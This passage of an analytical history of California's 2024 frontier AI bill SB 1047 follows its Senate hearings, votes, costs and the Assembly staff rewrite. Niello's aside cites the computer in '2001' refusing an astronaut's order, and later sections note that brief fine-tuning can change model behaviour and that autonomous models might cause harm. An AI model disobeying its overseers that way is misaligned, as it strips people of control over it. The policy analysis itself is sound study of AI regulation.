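Roger Niello, a Republican, then said that in other fields where California had acted before Congress, its controls could work inside the state. With AI, he said, California could pass whatever it wanted and still not prevent the harm if the other 49 states and the rest of the world did nothing. He took the danger seriously, and urged people to watch the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the ship's computer refuses an astronaut's order. Revanur's remark that all eyes were on California kept him from voting no, because a law there might guide others. He respected the effort but said he had not "gotten to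 yes yet" because he had too many questions about the text.

Wiener said a treaty including China would be ideal, if it ever happened, but that meanwhile California had the greatest concentration of AI innovation. He welcomed President Biden's efforts and a safety agreement the United States and Britain had signed the day before, but thought these commitments had to become law at some point.

The location of the leading developers weakened Niello's objection in 2024. Staff had named three examples of frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and all three companies had their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. The bill also defined developers without regard to where they were based. California could therefore have regulated the companies most likely to cross the threshold first. It would have had much more difficulty regulating a foreign company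 with no presence in the state. Daylami argued that the bill would therefore make Californians less safe, by slowing the companies that might build defences against foreign models. Her argument depends on how much the bill's duties would have slowed those companies, and she gave the committee no estimate.

Wiener was right to be pessimistic about Congress. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. But by late 2026 it had not enacted safety duties for developers of frontier models, and The Next Web reported that October that the main bill on the subject was still pending. Min had expected lobbyists to ask Congress to leave AI regulation to the states, but Congress also came under pressure to limit state laws. A 2025 budget bill included a provision meant to stop states from regulating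 AI, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that July.

### Wahab and Durazo

Aisha Wahab, a Democrat who had worked in technology, began from the same weakness as Min but drew the opposite conclusion. She said governments were behind on cybersecurity, could not match private salaries and kept falling victim to ransomware, which she saw as a reason to start investing. She found it odd that people doubted the state's ability to judge a safety determination when governments already handled environmental impact reports and many other assessments. She also thought $500 million was a very high threshold, and pointed out that the failure of a single cloud computing site can affect everyone who depends on it. She called the bill a framework to start with and offered to move it.

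The comparison with environmental reports is imperfect, because planners have decades of experience with those reports, while in 2024 nobody had an established way to show that a frontier model lacked a dangerous ability. But environmental reports are still a counterexample to the more general claim that a government cannot review technical documents written by the people it regulates.

María Elena Durazo, also a Democrat, was concerned about who would benefit from AI. She said millions of Californians still had no basic internet connection, and that without a deliberate effort AI would widen the same gaps in information, education and health care. She admitted she had no specific amendment to suggest.

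Wiener pointed to a separate bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on discrimination by algorithms. He said that CalCompute, the public pricing rules and the whistleblower protections in his own bill would level the playing field. These measures would mostly have helped researchers, start-ups and employees of AI companies. They would have done little for Durazo's constituents without broadband, and Wiener acknowledged that he was not exactly answering her question.

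### Umberg's seven points

Before he had to leave, Umberg listed for the record problems that he and Wiener had already discussed. Wiener conceded something on nearly all of them.

Umberg first raised the bill's timing. He did not believe the state could make every part of the act operational by January 1, 2025, given its budget and the condition of its own technology. Wiener was willing to phase in some parts, as long as the companies' safety testing began quickly. Starting with testing made sense because companies would pay for their own tests. But the testing duties depended on the Frontier Model Division. Developers had to send it their certificates and protocols and follow its guidance, so an early start would have needed some temporary arrangement.

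People had told Umberg that counting operations would soon be an outdated way to set the computing threshold. Wiener said the "similar performance" rule and the catch-all category of comparable harms already made the bill flexible. Umberg then asked about letting the Division change the metric itself. Wiener had not considered this but thought it worth discussing, and Assembly staff took up the idea in June. It would have let the law adapt without another act of the Legislature, but it would also have let the Division, whose competence Min doubted, decide which companies the law covered.

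Umberg's third question was about the enforcement provision, which let the Attorney General sue on "reasonable cause" to believe that someone was violating the act. He asked what the phrase meant. He did not think it was a defined legal term like *reasonable suspicion*, which can justify a brief police stop, or *probable cause*, the higher standard for an arrest. Wiener said that the Attorney General normally needs no particular level of proof to file a civil case, only good faith and a claim that is not frivolous. He had added the phrase to provide some threshold, and agreed to define it or remove it. Removing it would have made it easier to sue, because a defendant could no longer dispute whether the Attorney General had enough cause before the court considered the violation itself. Neither senator mentioned that the same undefined phrase also determined which disclosures the bill's whistleblower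 section protected.

Umberg was more worried about joint and several liability. He asked whether a $10 million company should be liable for the failure of a $100 billion company that no longer exists. He then gave an extreme case in which a party in the United States is 1 percent liable and a party overseas is 99 percent liable, but the American party pays everything.

If a model cost $100 million to develop, excluding labour, the penalty could be up to 10 percent of that, or $10 million, for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. For a first violation, a party that was 1 percent at fault would owe $100,000 if each party paid only its share. Under joint and several liability, the state could collect the full $10 million from it. Wiener was concerned that the state might be unable to collect from a company overseas. If a jury found such a company 80 percent responsible, the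 state would get only $2 million of the $10 million without joint liability. He agreed to add guardrails against extreme results.

Umberg, however, spoke of the small party paying 100 percent of the *damages*, which would be far more serious. Damages compensate people for their losses, and in a disaster of the size the bill contemplated they could reach $500 million or more. A 1 percent share of $500 million would be $5 million, but joint liability could make the small party pay all of it. Yet the staff analysis tied the rule to the "apportionment of penalties", which the bill capped by reference to the model's cost. A separate provision allowed joint liability among affiliated companies that had structured themselves to avoid paying. On the wording staff described, Umberg's worst case therefore seems to have been a penalty of $10 million or $30 million, which could still ruin a small company.

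He may also have overestimated the number of possible defendants. The bill's definition of a developer excluded people who only used a model or built applications on somebody else's, so they would not have owed the developer's duties.

His fifth point was that the protection for good-faith errors seemed to conflict with the rule that an unreasonable determination was no excuse. An error can be both honest and unreasonable. Suppose a company sincerely concludes that its model cannot help with a major cyberattack, but relies on a test that the US AI Safety Institute has already called unreliable. The good-faith protection might cover the company, but the other rule would leave it in violation.

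Wiener agreed that the two needed harmonising. The April 8 text already suggests how. The good-faith clause treated the developer as complying with only the part of the act about the determination before training. It applied only if the developer stopped operating the model until it had met its other duties, and a company that did so could comply with both clauses. The deadline was a more awkward problem. The developer had to report its error within 30 days of finishing training, so one that discovered an honest mistake four months after release would have had no protection. Umberg did not ask about this, though it could have mattered more to a developer than the conflict he raised.

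The exchange about jury instructions was mostly good-humoured. Umberg noted that in California these normally come from the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the courts, and not from an agency. Wiener said he would never want to step on the Council's toes. The bill did not really do that, because the Division would only submit proposals to the Council. The provision also mentioned lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability, although the enforcement section gave the right to sue under the act to the Attorney General. Presumably the instructions were for cases that injured people brought under ordinary tort law.

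The last item on the list, and the only one that plainly made the bill harsher, was punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. The bill did not provide for them. Wiener thought they should be available against someone who deliberately builds a model to shut off the country's water systems. Umberg warned him that they are not available for a violation of a statute unless the statute includes them, and suspected that Wiener would want to add them.

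### Who would gain from the treatment of derivative models

Finally, Umberg turned to the opponents. He had received only two letters against the bill and, by his account, "a bazillion phone calls". He asked one of the opponents to explain how a law that covered only the biggest companies could favour them.

Miers answered that the bill put duties on developers of *non-derivative* models. She read the definition of a derivative model as covering any model based on one already on the market, and took a non-derivative model to be a new model from a new entrant. On that reading, the incumbents' models and everything built on them would escape the duties, while newcomers would face what she had earlier called a regulatory moat. She said the 10^26 threshold might protect small companies for now, but start-ups would cross it too as computing improved. She cited Moore's law, the observation that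 the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chamber of Progress had argued in its letter that the bill would freeze innovation in models.

Wiener had already argued during Durazo's questions that Chamber of Progress's members included Google, Meta, Amazon and Uber, and that it was strange to hear their representative complain that the bill favoured those companies when many of its supporters were start-ups. After Miers's answer, he said that he fundamentally disagreed and that he represented perhaps the largest concentration of AI start-ups in the world. He offered to have Calvin respond, but Umberg declined, called Miers's concern legitimate and asked her for "language, not a concept" to fix it. Wiener made clear that he had not agreed to any such amendment.

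His point about the group's members is a reason to doubt the argument, since companies rarely lobby against a law that protects them from competitors. But a trade group can oppose a bill because of its costs and still choose the argument most likely to persuade legislators, so the group's membership does not show whether Miers had read the bill correctly.

She had mostly misread the bill's definition of derivative models. The definition did not distinguish between new and old companies, and it excluded any model trained entirely independently. If Google trained its next large model from scratch, the model would be non-derivative and Google would have every duty under the bill. If a three-person start-up fine-tuned a model that Meta had published, the result would be a derivative model and the start-up would have almost no duties, because most of the responsibility would stay with Meta. A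 newcomer somewhat behind the leaders could also rely on a safety determination that one of them had already made.

She could have made a narrower version of the argument, because the definition did not limit how much further training a derivative could receive. A company with a powerful older model might have kept training it far past the threshold and argued that the result was only a modified copy. Established companies had the best models to start from, although others could try the same with published weights.

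Her second argument, that costs would fall, was much better. The March text had no minimum cost, and Wiener's $100 million figure described what training above the threshold cost at the time. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and the price halves every two years, which is roughly what Miers had in mind. The table shows how the fixed threshold would then cover smaller and smaller companies, and how a $100 million minimum would change that.

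| Year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100 million | 1 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $25 million | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | $12.5 million | 8 × 10^26 |

The "similar performance" rule would have reached small companies even sooner, because it applied no matter how little computing a model took. At the rates of improvement that Epoch AI reports, a developer could have matched a $100 million model two years later for $4 million to $31 million, even if the price of computing had not fallen. Wiener had told Umberg minutes earlier that this rule was an advantage because it would keep the law from going out of date, but it was also the part of the bill most likely to cover start-ups.

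By July the bill had a minimum training cost. Orrick (2024), a law firm, quotes a definition that covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. This answers Miers's point about falling costs, because as prices drop, a model just over the computing threshold would no longer be covered, and the amount of computing needed for coverage would rise, as the last column of the table shows. However, the minimum would also exempt a dangerous model that cost $40 million to train.

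Even with the floor, a new company with enough money could come under the law. xAI, the first company in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26 operations, was founded only in 2023. That fits Miers's claim that new entrants would bear the duties, but a company that can afford that much computing is not the kind of start-up she and Umberg were worried about.

### The vote

Umberg handed the gavel to Scott Wilk, the Republican vice-chair, and left. Wahab moved the bill and asked her colleagues to "wrap it up with a vote". Wiener asked for an aye vote without making a closing speech. The motion was to pass the bill as amended and send it to the Governmental Organization Committee.

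The first count was 8–0. Wilk announced that the bill had enough votes and left the roll open for the chair, Umberg. When the committee returned to its open rolls later that afternoon, the secretary noted that Umberg had not yet voted, and the final count was 9–0. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Committee Roll Calls* (2024) confirms the final count and leaves the spaces beside Wilk and Niello blank. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that all nine Democrats voted aye and that the two members without a vote were the committee's only Republicans.

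Niello had explained his position during the hearing. Wilk gave no reason for not voting, though he was present and chairing the meeting when the secretary called the roll.

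## Two more Senate committees and the floor vote of May 21

### Governmental Organization, April 23

After Judiciary, SB 1047 went to the Senate's Governmental Organization Committee, which spends much of its time on alcohol licences. On the morning it heard SB 1047, it also considered whether businesses with such licences could sponsor events at a Hollywood cemetery, and whether a county fairground could sell liquor without a full kitchen. The Rules Committee probably sent the bill there because it would have created a new state office and a public computing cluster, both of which California Senate Judiciary Committee staff mentioned at the start of their analysis. The Governmental Organization Committee also had some background in AI, having held a joint informational hearing on the subject with a budget subcommittee on February 21, a week after the referral. *California at the Forefront*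 (2024), the committee's background paper for that hearing, reported that California had 35 of the world's top 50 AI firms.

Few members heard Wiener present the bill. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), a transcript of the hearing, shows that the chair, Bill Dodd, opened the meeting without a quorum. "It is good to hang out with the two of you," Wiener told Dodd and the vice-chair, Scott Wilk. Dodd left partway through Wiener's speech to present his own bill in another committee, and Wilk took over.

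Wiener began with the amendments he had made since the Judiciary hearing, which were in the text printed on April 16. He said they did the following:

- clarified what counted as covered guidance
- let the Frontier Model Division issue guidance to help developers work out whether the bill covered a model, and whether the model qualified for a *limited duty exemption*, the new name for the relief that came with a positive safety determination
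- clarified the role of the Judicial Council
- reconciled the protection for good-faith errors with the rule against unreasonable determinations
- made clear that the Attorney General could seek punitive damages
- strengthened the whistleblower procedures and clarified the definition of a safety incident
- deleted the provision on joint and several liability

Four of these addressed points that Umberg had raised on April 2. Wiener's list did not mention two other points he had raised, the January 2025 start date and the undefined phrase "reasonable cause".

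The deletion was a smaller concession than it sounded. Wiener told the committee that existing law already provided for joint and several liability and would still apply, and that he had removed the clause only so that nobody would think the bill overrode that law. Under Proposition 51, which California voters passed in 1986, injured people can still collect all their economic losses from any one liable party, while each party pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Umberg's company with 1 percent of the fault could therefore still have faced a ruinous claim for economic losses in an ordinary lawsuit. But the deleted clause was about penalties, and it is less clear that existing law would have let the state collect an entire penalty from one party. The deletion may therefore have reduced small companies' exposure to penalties, even though Wiener said he did not intend to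 change anything.

As another example of the danger, he told the committee that in 2022 an AI model had generated tens of thousands of new toxins as dangerous as the worst known nerve agents. The experiment was real, but it was a poor argument for this bill. Researchers at a small pharmaceutical company had reversed one goal of a drug discovery program so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The results were predictions, and the researchers did not make any of the molecules. The program also used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so SB 1047 would not have covered it. If anything, the example supported the industry coalition's complaint that a model's size is a poor guide to its risk.

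### The witnesses and one question

Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, spoke almost entirely about market power. She said that computing capacity was the most important limit on AI development and that a few companies decided who could use it. Meta planned to buy 350,000 specialised chips, she said, while Stanford's main AI research lab had 68. She also cited a British warning about a web of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia. She attributed the warning to a government minister, but it came from the Competition and Markets Authority, an independent regulator. Her remedy was CalCompute, which she compared to California's public investment in stem cell research.

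Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice explained the safety duties more clearly than his colleague Sneha Revanur had three weeks earlier. He named biological weapons and large cyberattacks as the risks, and told the committee that developers would have to test their models, adopt safety practices and report their findings to the government. Three more people gave their names in support: a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a representative of the Future of Life Institute, and a start-up founder who said he was advising on the bill.

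Ben Golombek of CalChamber, filling in for a colleague, was the only main witness against the bill. He largely repeated CalChamber's case from April 2, including its objection to "positive safety determinations," which he still called by their old name. He added that of CalChamber's nearly 15,000 members, most of those it had heard from with concerns were small businesses, especially in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. A representative of TechNet, another industry group, also stated his opposition and said he looked forward to working on amendments.

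Wiener had already said that Imbue, a start-up that would itself be subject to the bill, supported it without reservation. Imbue's letter was good evidence that at least one start-up did not fear the duties. But few start-ups expected to train a covered model, and Golombek's members were more likely to build products on other companies' models. Nobody asked Wiener or Golombek the question that mattered to those members, which was whether the duties on large developers would make these models more expensive or harder to get.

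The committee's only question came from Bob Archuleta, a Democrat, who asked whether developers were taking security seriously enough. Wiener answered that many already used *red teaming*, in which outsiders try to make a model do something harmful, and that the bill would make sure all of them did so reasonably. If testing showed that a model might shut down the power grid, the developer would have to take steps to prevent it. He did not expect developers to reduce the risk to zero.

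Wilk then explained why he had abstained in Judiciary. "I think a lot of this is over our heads," he said. He had since been reading about AI and had concluded that its dangers were as real as its benefits. Because the federal government was not acting, he said, he would rather err on the side of safety than of innovation. He based his aye vote on this general view of AI and did not discuss any provision of the bill.

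Dodd, who had returned, praised the amendments and recommended an aye vote. Once the committee had a quorum, it passed the bill 11–0, with no vote recorded for five members. At most three of the eleven had spoken about the bill during the hearing.

### The suspense file at work

Wiener amended the bill again on April 30, and the Senate Appropriations Committee took it up on May 6. The agenda listed 99 measures, of which three were eligible to pass that day and the rest were candidates for the suspense file. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024) shows how quickly the hearing moved. The legislators carrying the suspense candidates had all waived their right to present them. The chair, Anna Caballero, asked witnesses to keep to the fiscal aspects of each bill and avoid long policy discussions. The Department of Finance, which often advises the committee on costs, had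 no file on any of the 99 measures and sent nobody.

When Caballero called SB 1047, a lobbyist for the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce stated its support in one sentence. Caballero then asked for opponents, but nobody came forward, not even CalChamber, which had opposed the bill at both earlier hearings. She moved the bill to the suspense file "without objection." The official record lists a 7–0 vote, but the members did not vote one by one. Wiener was standing in for Angelique Ashby on the committee that day, so the seven probably included him.

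A bill usually goes to the suspense file because of its cost. *California Lawmakers Hold Hundreds of Bills in Suspense Amid Budget Deficit* (Gillmore, 2024) gives the threshold as $50,000 to the general fund, the state's main account, or $150,000 to any fund. The file is meant to let the committee choose among all the expensive bills once it knows how much money the state has, but it also lets legislators stop a bill without arguing against it in public. According to LAist's *California budget deficit sidelines more bills*, the bills sent there may also be "politically dicey". Members do not debate at the second hearing, and Gillmore reports that they have settled most outcomes beforehand.

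That hearing was on May 16. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024) is a 26-page list of 341 Senate measures, according to its heading. The entry for SB 1047 gives only the bill's number, author, title and result, "Do pass as amended (5/0)". Bills that failed are marked "Held in Committee and under submission". The list gives no reasons for either result.

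Ashby's SB 970, another AI bill, went to the suspense file on May 6 in the same way as SB 1047, with support from the same Los Angeles lobbyist and no opposition, but the committee held it on May 16. The members may have thought it too expensive, badly drafted, or less important than the other AI bills they passed that day, which included a research hub and Josh Becker's transparency bill, SB 942. The public record of the two hearings is consistent with any of these explanations, so an outsider can't tell from it why the committee held the bill.

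A bill's author learns whether it survived and what the committee wants to change. Everyone else could see the effect of the amendments on SB 1047 only by comparing its new text, printed the same day, with the old one. Wiener told CalMatters (2024) that the process, his fifteenth since he joined the Senate, never got "less stressful or anxiety-inducing". Nine of his 12 bills at risk survived.

The committee had five Democrats and two Republicans, and it passed dozens of other bills that day by 5–2. The two members who did not vote on SB 1047 were therefore probably the Republicans. They seem to have been willing to oppose other bills openly but apparently preferred not to take a side on this one.

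### What the bill would have cost

SB 1047 would have required public money for the Frontier Model Division, CalCompute and enforcement by the Attorney General. The suspense threshold is almost no guide to the amount, because a single senior official can cost the state more than $150,000 a year in pay and benefits. The way the bill would have paid for each part is more informative.

Fees were supposed to fund the Division. The copy of the bill held by CalMatters allowed it to charge them and put the money in a new Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, which it could spend only after the Legislature appropriated it. But no covered model existed yet, so the Division would have had to hire experts and write guidance before it had anyone to charge. The state would have had to advance the money for at least the Division's first months.

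Once there were developers to charge, they could easily have afforded the fees. Suppose the Division cost $5 million a year and only two companies had covered models. Each would owe $2.5 million, or 2.5 percent of the cost of a single $100 million training run. That would be a nuisance but hardly a reason to leave California. Min raised a harder problem, which was whether the state could attract good enough people at all. Fees would not solve that if civil service salaries did not rise.

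CalCompute, which the bill left to a later budget, could have cost far more than the Division. One percent of Meta's planned purchase, which Olle had used as a comparison, would be 3,500 chips. At about $30,000 each, a common estimate for Nvidia's leading chip at the time, they would cost about $105 million, not including a building, electricity or staff. New York was planning a similar project for its universities, Empire AI, at more than $400 million, with up to $275 million from the state.

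The stem cell research that Olle cited as a precedent also had funding that CalCompute lacked. California voters approved $3 billion in bonds for that research in 2004 and another $5.5 billion in 2020. SB 1047 would have created a plan for CalCompute without any such funding, which made the project easy to vote for but left it unclear whether anyone would build it.

The Attorney General's costs were the hardest to predict, because they depended on whether the bill covered any models and whether companies broke the law. A single contested case could require years of work and expensive technical witnesses. Penalties might eventually repay some of this, but only if the state won.

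The timing was bad for new spending. On May 10, six days before the suspense hearing, Governor Newsom presented a revised budget with a remaining shortfall of $27.6 billion, after the Legislature had agreed to $17.3 billion in savings and other measures. A Division costing $5 million would have amounted to less than 0.02 percent of that gap, and a cluster on New York's scale to about 1 percent. The deficit was therefore no serious obstacle to the safety duties, which fell mainly on companies, but it was a very good reason to doubt that CalCompute would get money soon. Wiener chaired the Senate's budget committee, so he was in a better position than most to know this.

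### The Senate floor

The full Senate voted on the evening of Tuesday, May 21, three working days after the committee's amendments were printed and one day after the floor analysis. Each house had to pass its own bills by that Friday, so senators were hurrying to get through 110 that day. CalMatters' *Senate Floor* (2024) records that they had finished 75 before a 45-minute dinner break. SB 1047 was the fourth bill after the break.

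Wiener told his colleagues that the bill's two main goals were to ensure the responsible development of very powerful models and to promote competition and innovation in AI. Much of the rest of his speech repeated what he had told the committees about the inaction of Congress, the cost of a covered model and the basic precautions he wanted. He described CalCompute, named the bill's supporters, and promised to keep taking suggestions from start-ups and open-source developers so that the bill would affect only the largest models. He did not mention the Frontier Model Division, the Attorney General, penalties or the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

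Steven Glazer, who was presiding, asked whether any senator wanted to speak, and none did. The bill passed 32–1.

Fatigue alone does not explain the silence on SB 1047. The next bill, which banned thick plastic grocery bags, drew speeches from three senators besides its author and an argument over who kept the ten cents shoppers pay for a bag. Senators were evidently willing to argue about AI when it affected shops and jobs in their districts, because later that evening they had a long debate about a bill on self-checkout machines that had included AI provisions. Umberg said he had been negotiating those provisions until ten minutes earlier, and had insisted on removing a requirement that employers assess AI before using it. Brian Dahle, a Republican, complained that the Senate was voting on changes it had not seen.

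### Who held back

Economic Security California Action (2024) said the next day that the bill had passed with "broad bipartisan support". Republicans held eight of the 40 seats, and at least two of them, Wilk and Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, voted aye. The support was therefore bipartisan, but "broad" is more doubtful because most of the other Republicans did not vote for the bill. It received 32 ayes in total, so no more than 30 of the 32 Democrats can have voted for it.

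Ben Allen was one of the Democrats who did not vote. Umberg told the Senate later that evening that Allen was away because his child was being born. The other six all voted no in August, and the votes taken immediately before and after SB 1047 in May suggest that most of them were in the room.

| Bill, in order | Subject | Ayes–noes | Senators voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 984 | Labour agreements on public projects | 28–10 | 38 |
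| SB 1016 | Health data on Latino groups | 34–0 | 34 |
| SB 1032 | Forgiving state housing loans | 31–7 | 38 |
| SB 1047 | Frontier AI models | 32–1 | 33 |
| SB 1053 | Plastic grocery bags | 30–7 | 37 |

Only one senator besides Allen did not vote on the housing bill, so at least five of the six must have voted on it just before not voting on SB 1047. They could all have stepped out for a few minutes, but it is much more likely that they chose not to vote. Together with their votes in August, this is strong evidence that about seven senators, still a small minority, opposed SB 1047 in May. That count includes the one senator who voted no in May and again in August.

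### How closely the Senate looked

After the Judiciary hearing, senators asked only one question about SB 1047 in public. No opponent spoke on May 6, and only Wiener spoke on May 21. If the Senate examined the bill closely after April 2, it did so in private meetings and staff work. The 32–1 vote is good evidence that senators liked the bill's aim and saw little political risk in supporting it, but weak evidence that they had studied how its duties would work. Wilk had said openly that many of them found the subject too difficult.

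This is reasonable, since a vote in the first house is often a vote to keep a bill alive while its author improves it. Min had supported SB 1047 in Judiciary on roughly those terms, and on the self-checkout bill Umberg accepted a promise of amendments in the Assembly instead of a finished text. The Senate would also vote on SB 1047 again if the Assembly changed it. But this approach works only if somebody does the detailed work later, and it makes a lopsided early vote a poor guide to support for the final bill.

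Criticism of the bill also came late. Wiener told an Assembly committee on June 18 that heavy feedback had begun only about two months before, which would be mid-April, after Judiciary had voted and at about the time of the Governmental Organization hearing. Umberg's many phone calls show that the bill had drawn some attention before then. By the middle of June, staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee were writing of "commentary, consternation, and misconception". Almost none of this had come up in the Senate's public sessions, apart from Wiener's promise on the floor to keep listening to start-ups and open-source developers.

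## How Assembly Privacy Committee staff rewrote the bill

Wiener amended SB 1047 again on June 5, before any Assembly committee had heard it. The new text, reproduced on the bill-tracking site Legiplex, dropped the rule on models of "similar or greater performance" and covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. It also eased the standard for the limited duty exemption by requiring a developer to give reasonable assurance that the model lacked a hazardous capability, rather than to "reasonably exclude" one. The text specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

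Staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee thought the bill still needed a lot of work. They mostly quoted the Senate Judiciary analysis on the general case for regulation, and used their own commentary for the amendments their committee was proposing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) explained those amendments in about four pages of its analysis for the June 18 hearing, then printed most of the bill with the changes marked. Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney prepared the analysis. The committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* lists Tosney as chief consultant, a job CalChamber's witness Ronak Daylami had once held.

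### The end of the limited duty exemption

Staff's biggest change was to remove the limited duty exemption. They objected that developers had to assess a model "before a model has been trained—that is, before it exists". They supported this with CalChamber's catch-22 argument, which Senate Judiciary staff had already answered. Under the June 5 text, a developer still did not need the exemption to start training, and had a second chance to claim it after testing the finished model. But if few developers could honestly claim the exemption before training, it did little except confuse people, so staff had a fair reason to remove it.

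Staff also argued that it made little sense to exempt some models completely, because the whole bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain size were inherently risky. That argument was reasonable in 2024, when no model that large existed, but it gets weaker with time. A model just over the threshold will eventually be well behind the leading models and no more dangerous than many already in use. The exemption would have freed the developer of such a model from most of the bill's duties. Staff meant to handle these cases by letting the Frontier Model Division raise the threshold.

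Under the amended text, every developer of a covered model had to take precautions before training, then assess the finished model and put safeguards in place before using or releasing it. The developer also had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury within 30 days of release and every year afterwards.

The rewrite removed several other provisions that the commentary did not discuss individually. The most important was the ban on starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The amended text required only "other reasonable measures" against such risks. This removed most of what was left of the catch-22. Before training, the protocol still had to give reasonable assurance that a developer who followed it would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. But a developer can give that assurance about a procedure before it has a model, for example by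 committing to stop if the tests go badly.

Developers also no longer had to implement all "covered guidance", a broad category of official advice and industry practice that Senate staff had found too vague. They only had to consider applicable guidance from the Division, NIST and other reputable standards bodies. But the bill lost its most concrete test of reasonableness, which counted a risk as foreseeable if another developer or a recognised testing body had already identified it. Staff deleted the test along with the exemption because it applied only there. They could have kept it to help courts decide when the risk of releasing a model was unreasonable.

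### Copies, developers and the word "refrain"

Staff found a loophole in the definition of a derivative model. The definition included an unmodified copy but did not require that someone else own it. Most of the bill's requirements did not apply to derivatives, so a developer could train a model, copy it to other machines and treat the copy as exempt. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for both "covered models and covered model derivatives".

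The loophole was probably smaller than staff suggested. The June 5 text assigned the pre-release duties to the developer of "the nonderivative version" of a model, and a company that copied its own model would still have been that developer. But fixing the wording was better than leaving the question to a court.

The definition of a developer had a similar problem because it excluded several kinds of business, including "a computing cluster". Staff asked whether OpenAI would stop being a developer if it bought a cluster and used it only to train its next model. They redefined a developer as anyone who carries out the initial training of a covered model or fine-tunes an existing one heavily enough to create a new covered model.

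The complaint about "refrain" was less convincing. The June 5 text directed developers to "refrain" from releasing a model while an unreasonable risk remained. Staff looked up Merriam-Webster's definition, which mentions resisting "a passing impulse", and concluded that the bill arguably only required developers to try their best. But the provision said that a developer "shall" refrain, and a court would very likely have read that as a ban. The amended text said plainly that a developer "shall not" release such a model.

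The new sentence also changed what the ban covered. The old one covered only the risk that "an individual" might use the model to cause a critical harm, while the new one also covered the risk that the model might cause one by itself. But the new sentence applied only to commercial or public use, while the old one had also mentioned "widespread" use. Staff summarised the new sentence as a ban on "using or releasing" dangerous models. This summary was too broad, because a company could have argued that the ban did not stop it from running a dangerous model privately for its own research, although it would still have had to assess the model and install safeguards first.

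### What counted as a critical harm

The bill had used "hazardous capability" and "critical harm" almost interchangeably, and had defined critical harm by reference to hazardous capability. Staff rewrote the bill around critical harm and changed the list of harms slightly. Cyberattacks and the conduct of autonomous models now counted if they caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage, where previously only the damage had counted. But an autonomous model's conduct now also had to amount to a serious or violent felony, while the June 5 text had included any Penal Code violation that hurt a person or involved stealing or damaging property.

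Staff also replaced the condition that a harm be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. They wrote that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the model's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. The example shows the flaw in the wording, but a stabbing spree would be unlikely to cause the $500 million of damage that the June 5 text required. The example fits the amended list of harms better, because that list included mass casualties.

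Wiener and the sponsors said the condition was meant only to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee's version therefore excluded harms caused or enabled by information from a model "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible". This solved the robot problem, but it may have created a bigger one for weapons. If a model helped a novice by collecting facts from a hundred published papers, putting the steps in order and explaining what went wrong after a failed attempt, its developer could have argued that every fact was public. The old condition dealt with this case better because it depended on how much harder the harm would be to cause without the model.

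### Full shutdown and open-source models

Open-source developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and change them. Many objected to the shutdown requirement because they worried that only developers of closed models could meet it, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The June 5 text included an exception meant to reassure them. It covered models obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and without separate negotiation, which seems to describe a standard licence that anyone can accept. CalChamber called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient.

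Staff replaced the whole definition of a full shutdown with one that meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Since unmodified copies counted as derivatives, a developer had no duty to stop a copy it didn't control on a stranger's computer. Staff added that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of into the model itself. They wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy".

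The kill switch requirement did not cover derivatives outside the developer's control, but two other rules did. Before releasing a model, a developer had to take reasonable steps to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm, and it could not release the model if they posed an unreasonable risk. A company that wanted to publish its weights would have had to judge beforehand what strangers might make from the model, even though it would not have had to shut down their versions.

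### How little fine-tuning it takes

The extent of that responsibility depended on how much fine-tuning somebody else could do before the result counted as that person's own model. The June 5 text set the limit at 25 percent of the computing used in the original training. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger Zvi, discusses this limit under the heading "The Big Fix". The committee's text instead used a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30 percent of the 10^26 threshold. Staff discussed this figure as though it were already in the bill, but it appeared only in their own amendments.

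The two rules give similar results for a model near the threshold and very different ones for larger models.

| Operations in original training | June 5 line | Committee's line | Committee's line as share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 30 percent |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 6 percent |
| 1 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 percent |

Staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much additional training. To explain why, they compared the amount of text used in fine-tuning and original training, measured in *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. According to staff, OpenAI claimed that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 samples. At 2,048 tokens each, 100 samples contain about 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, according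 to a leak, or about 65 million times as many.

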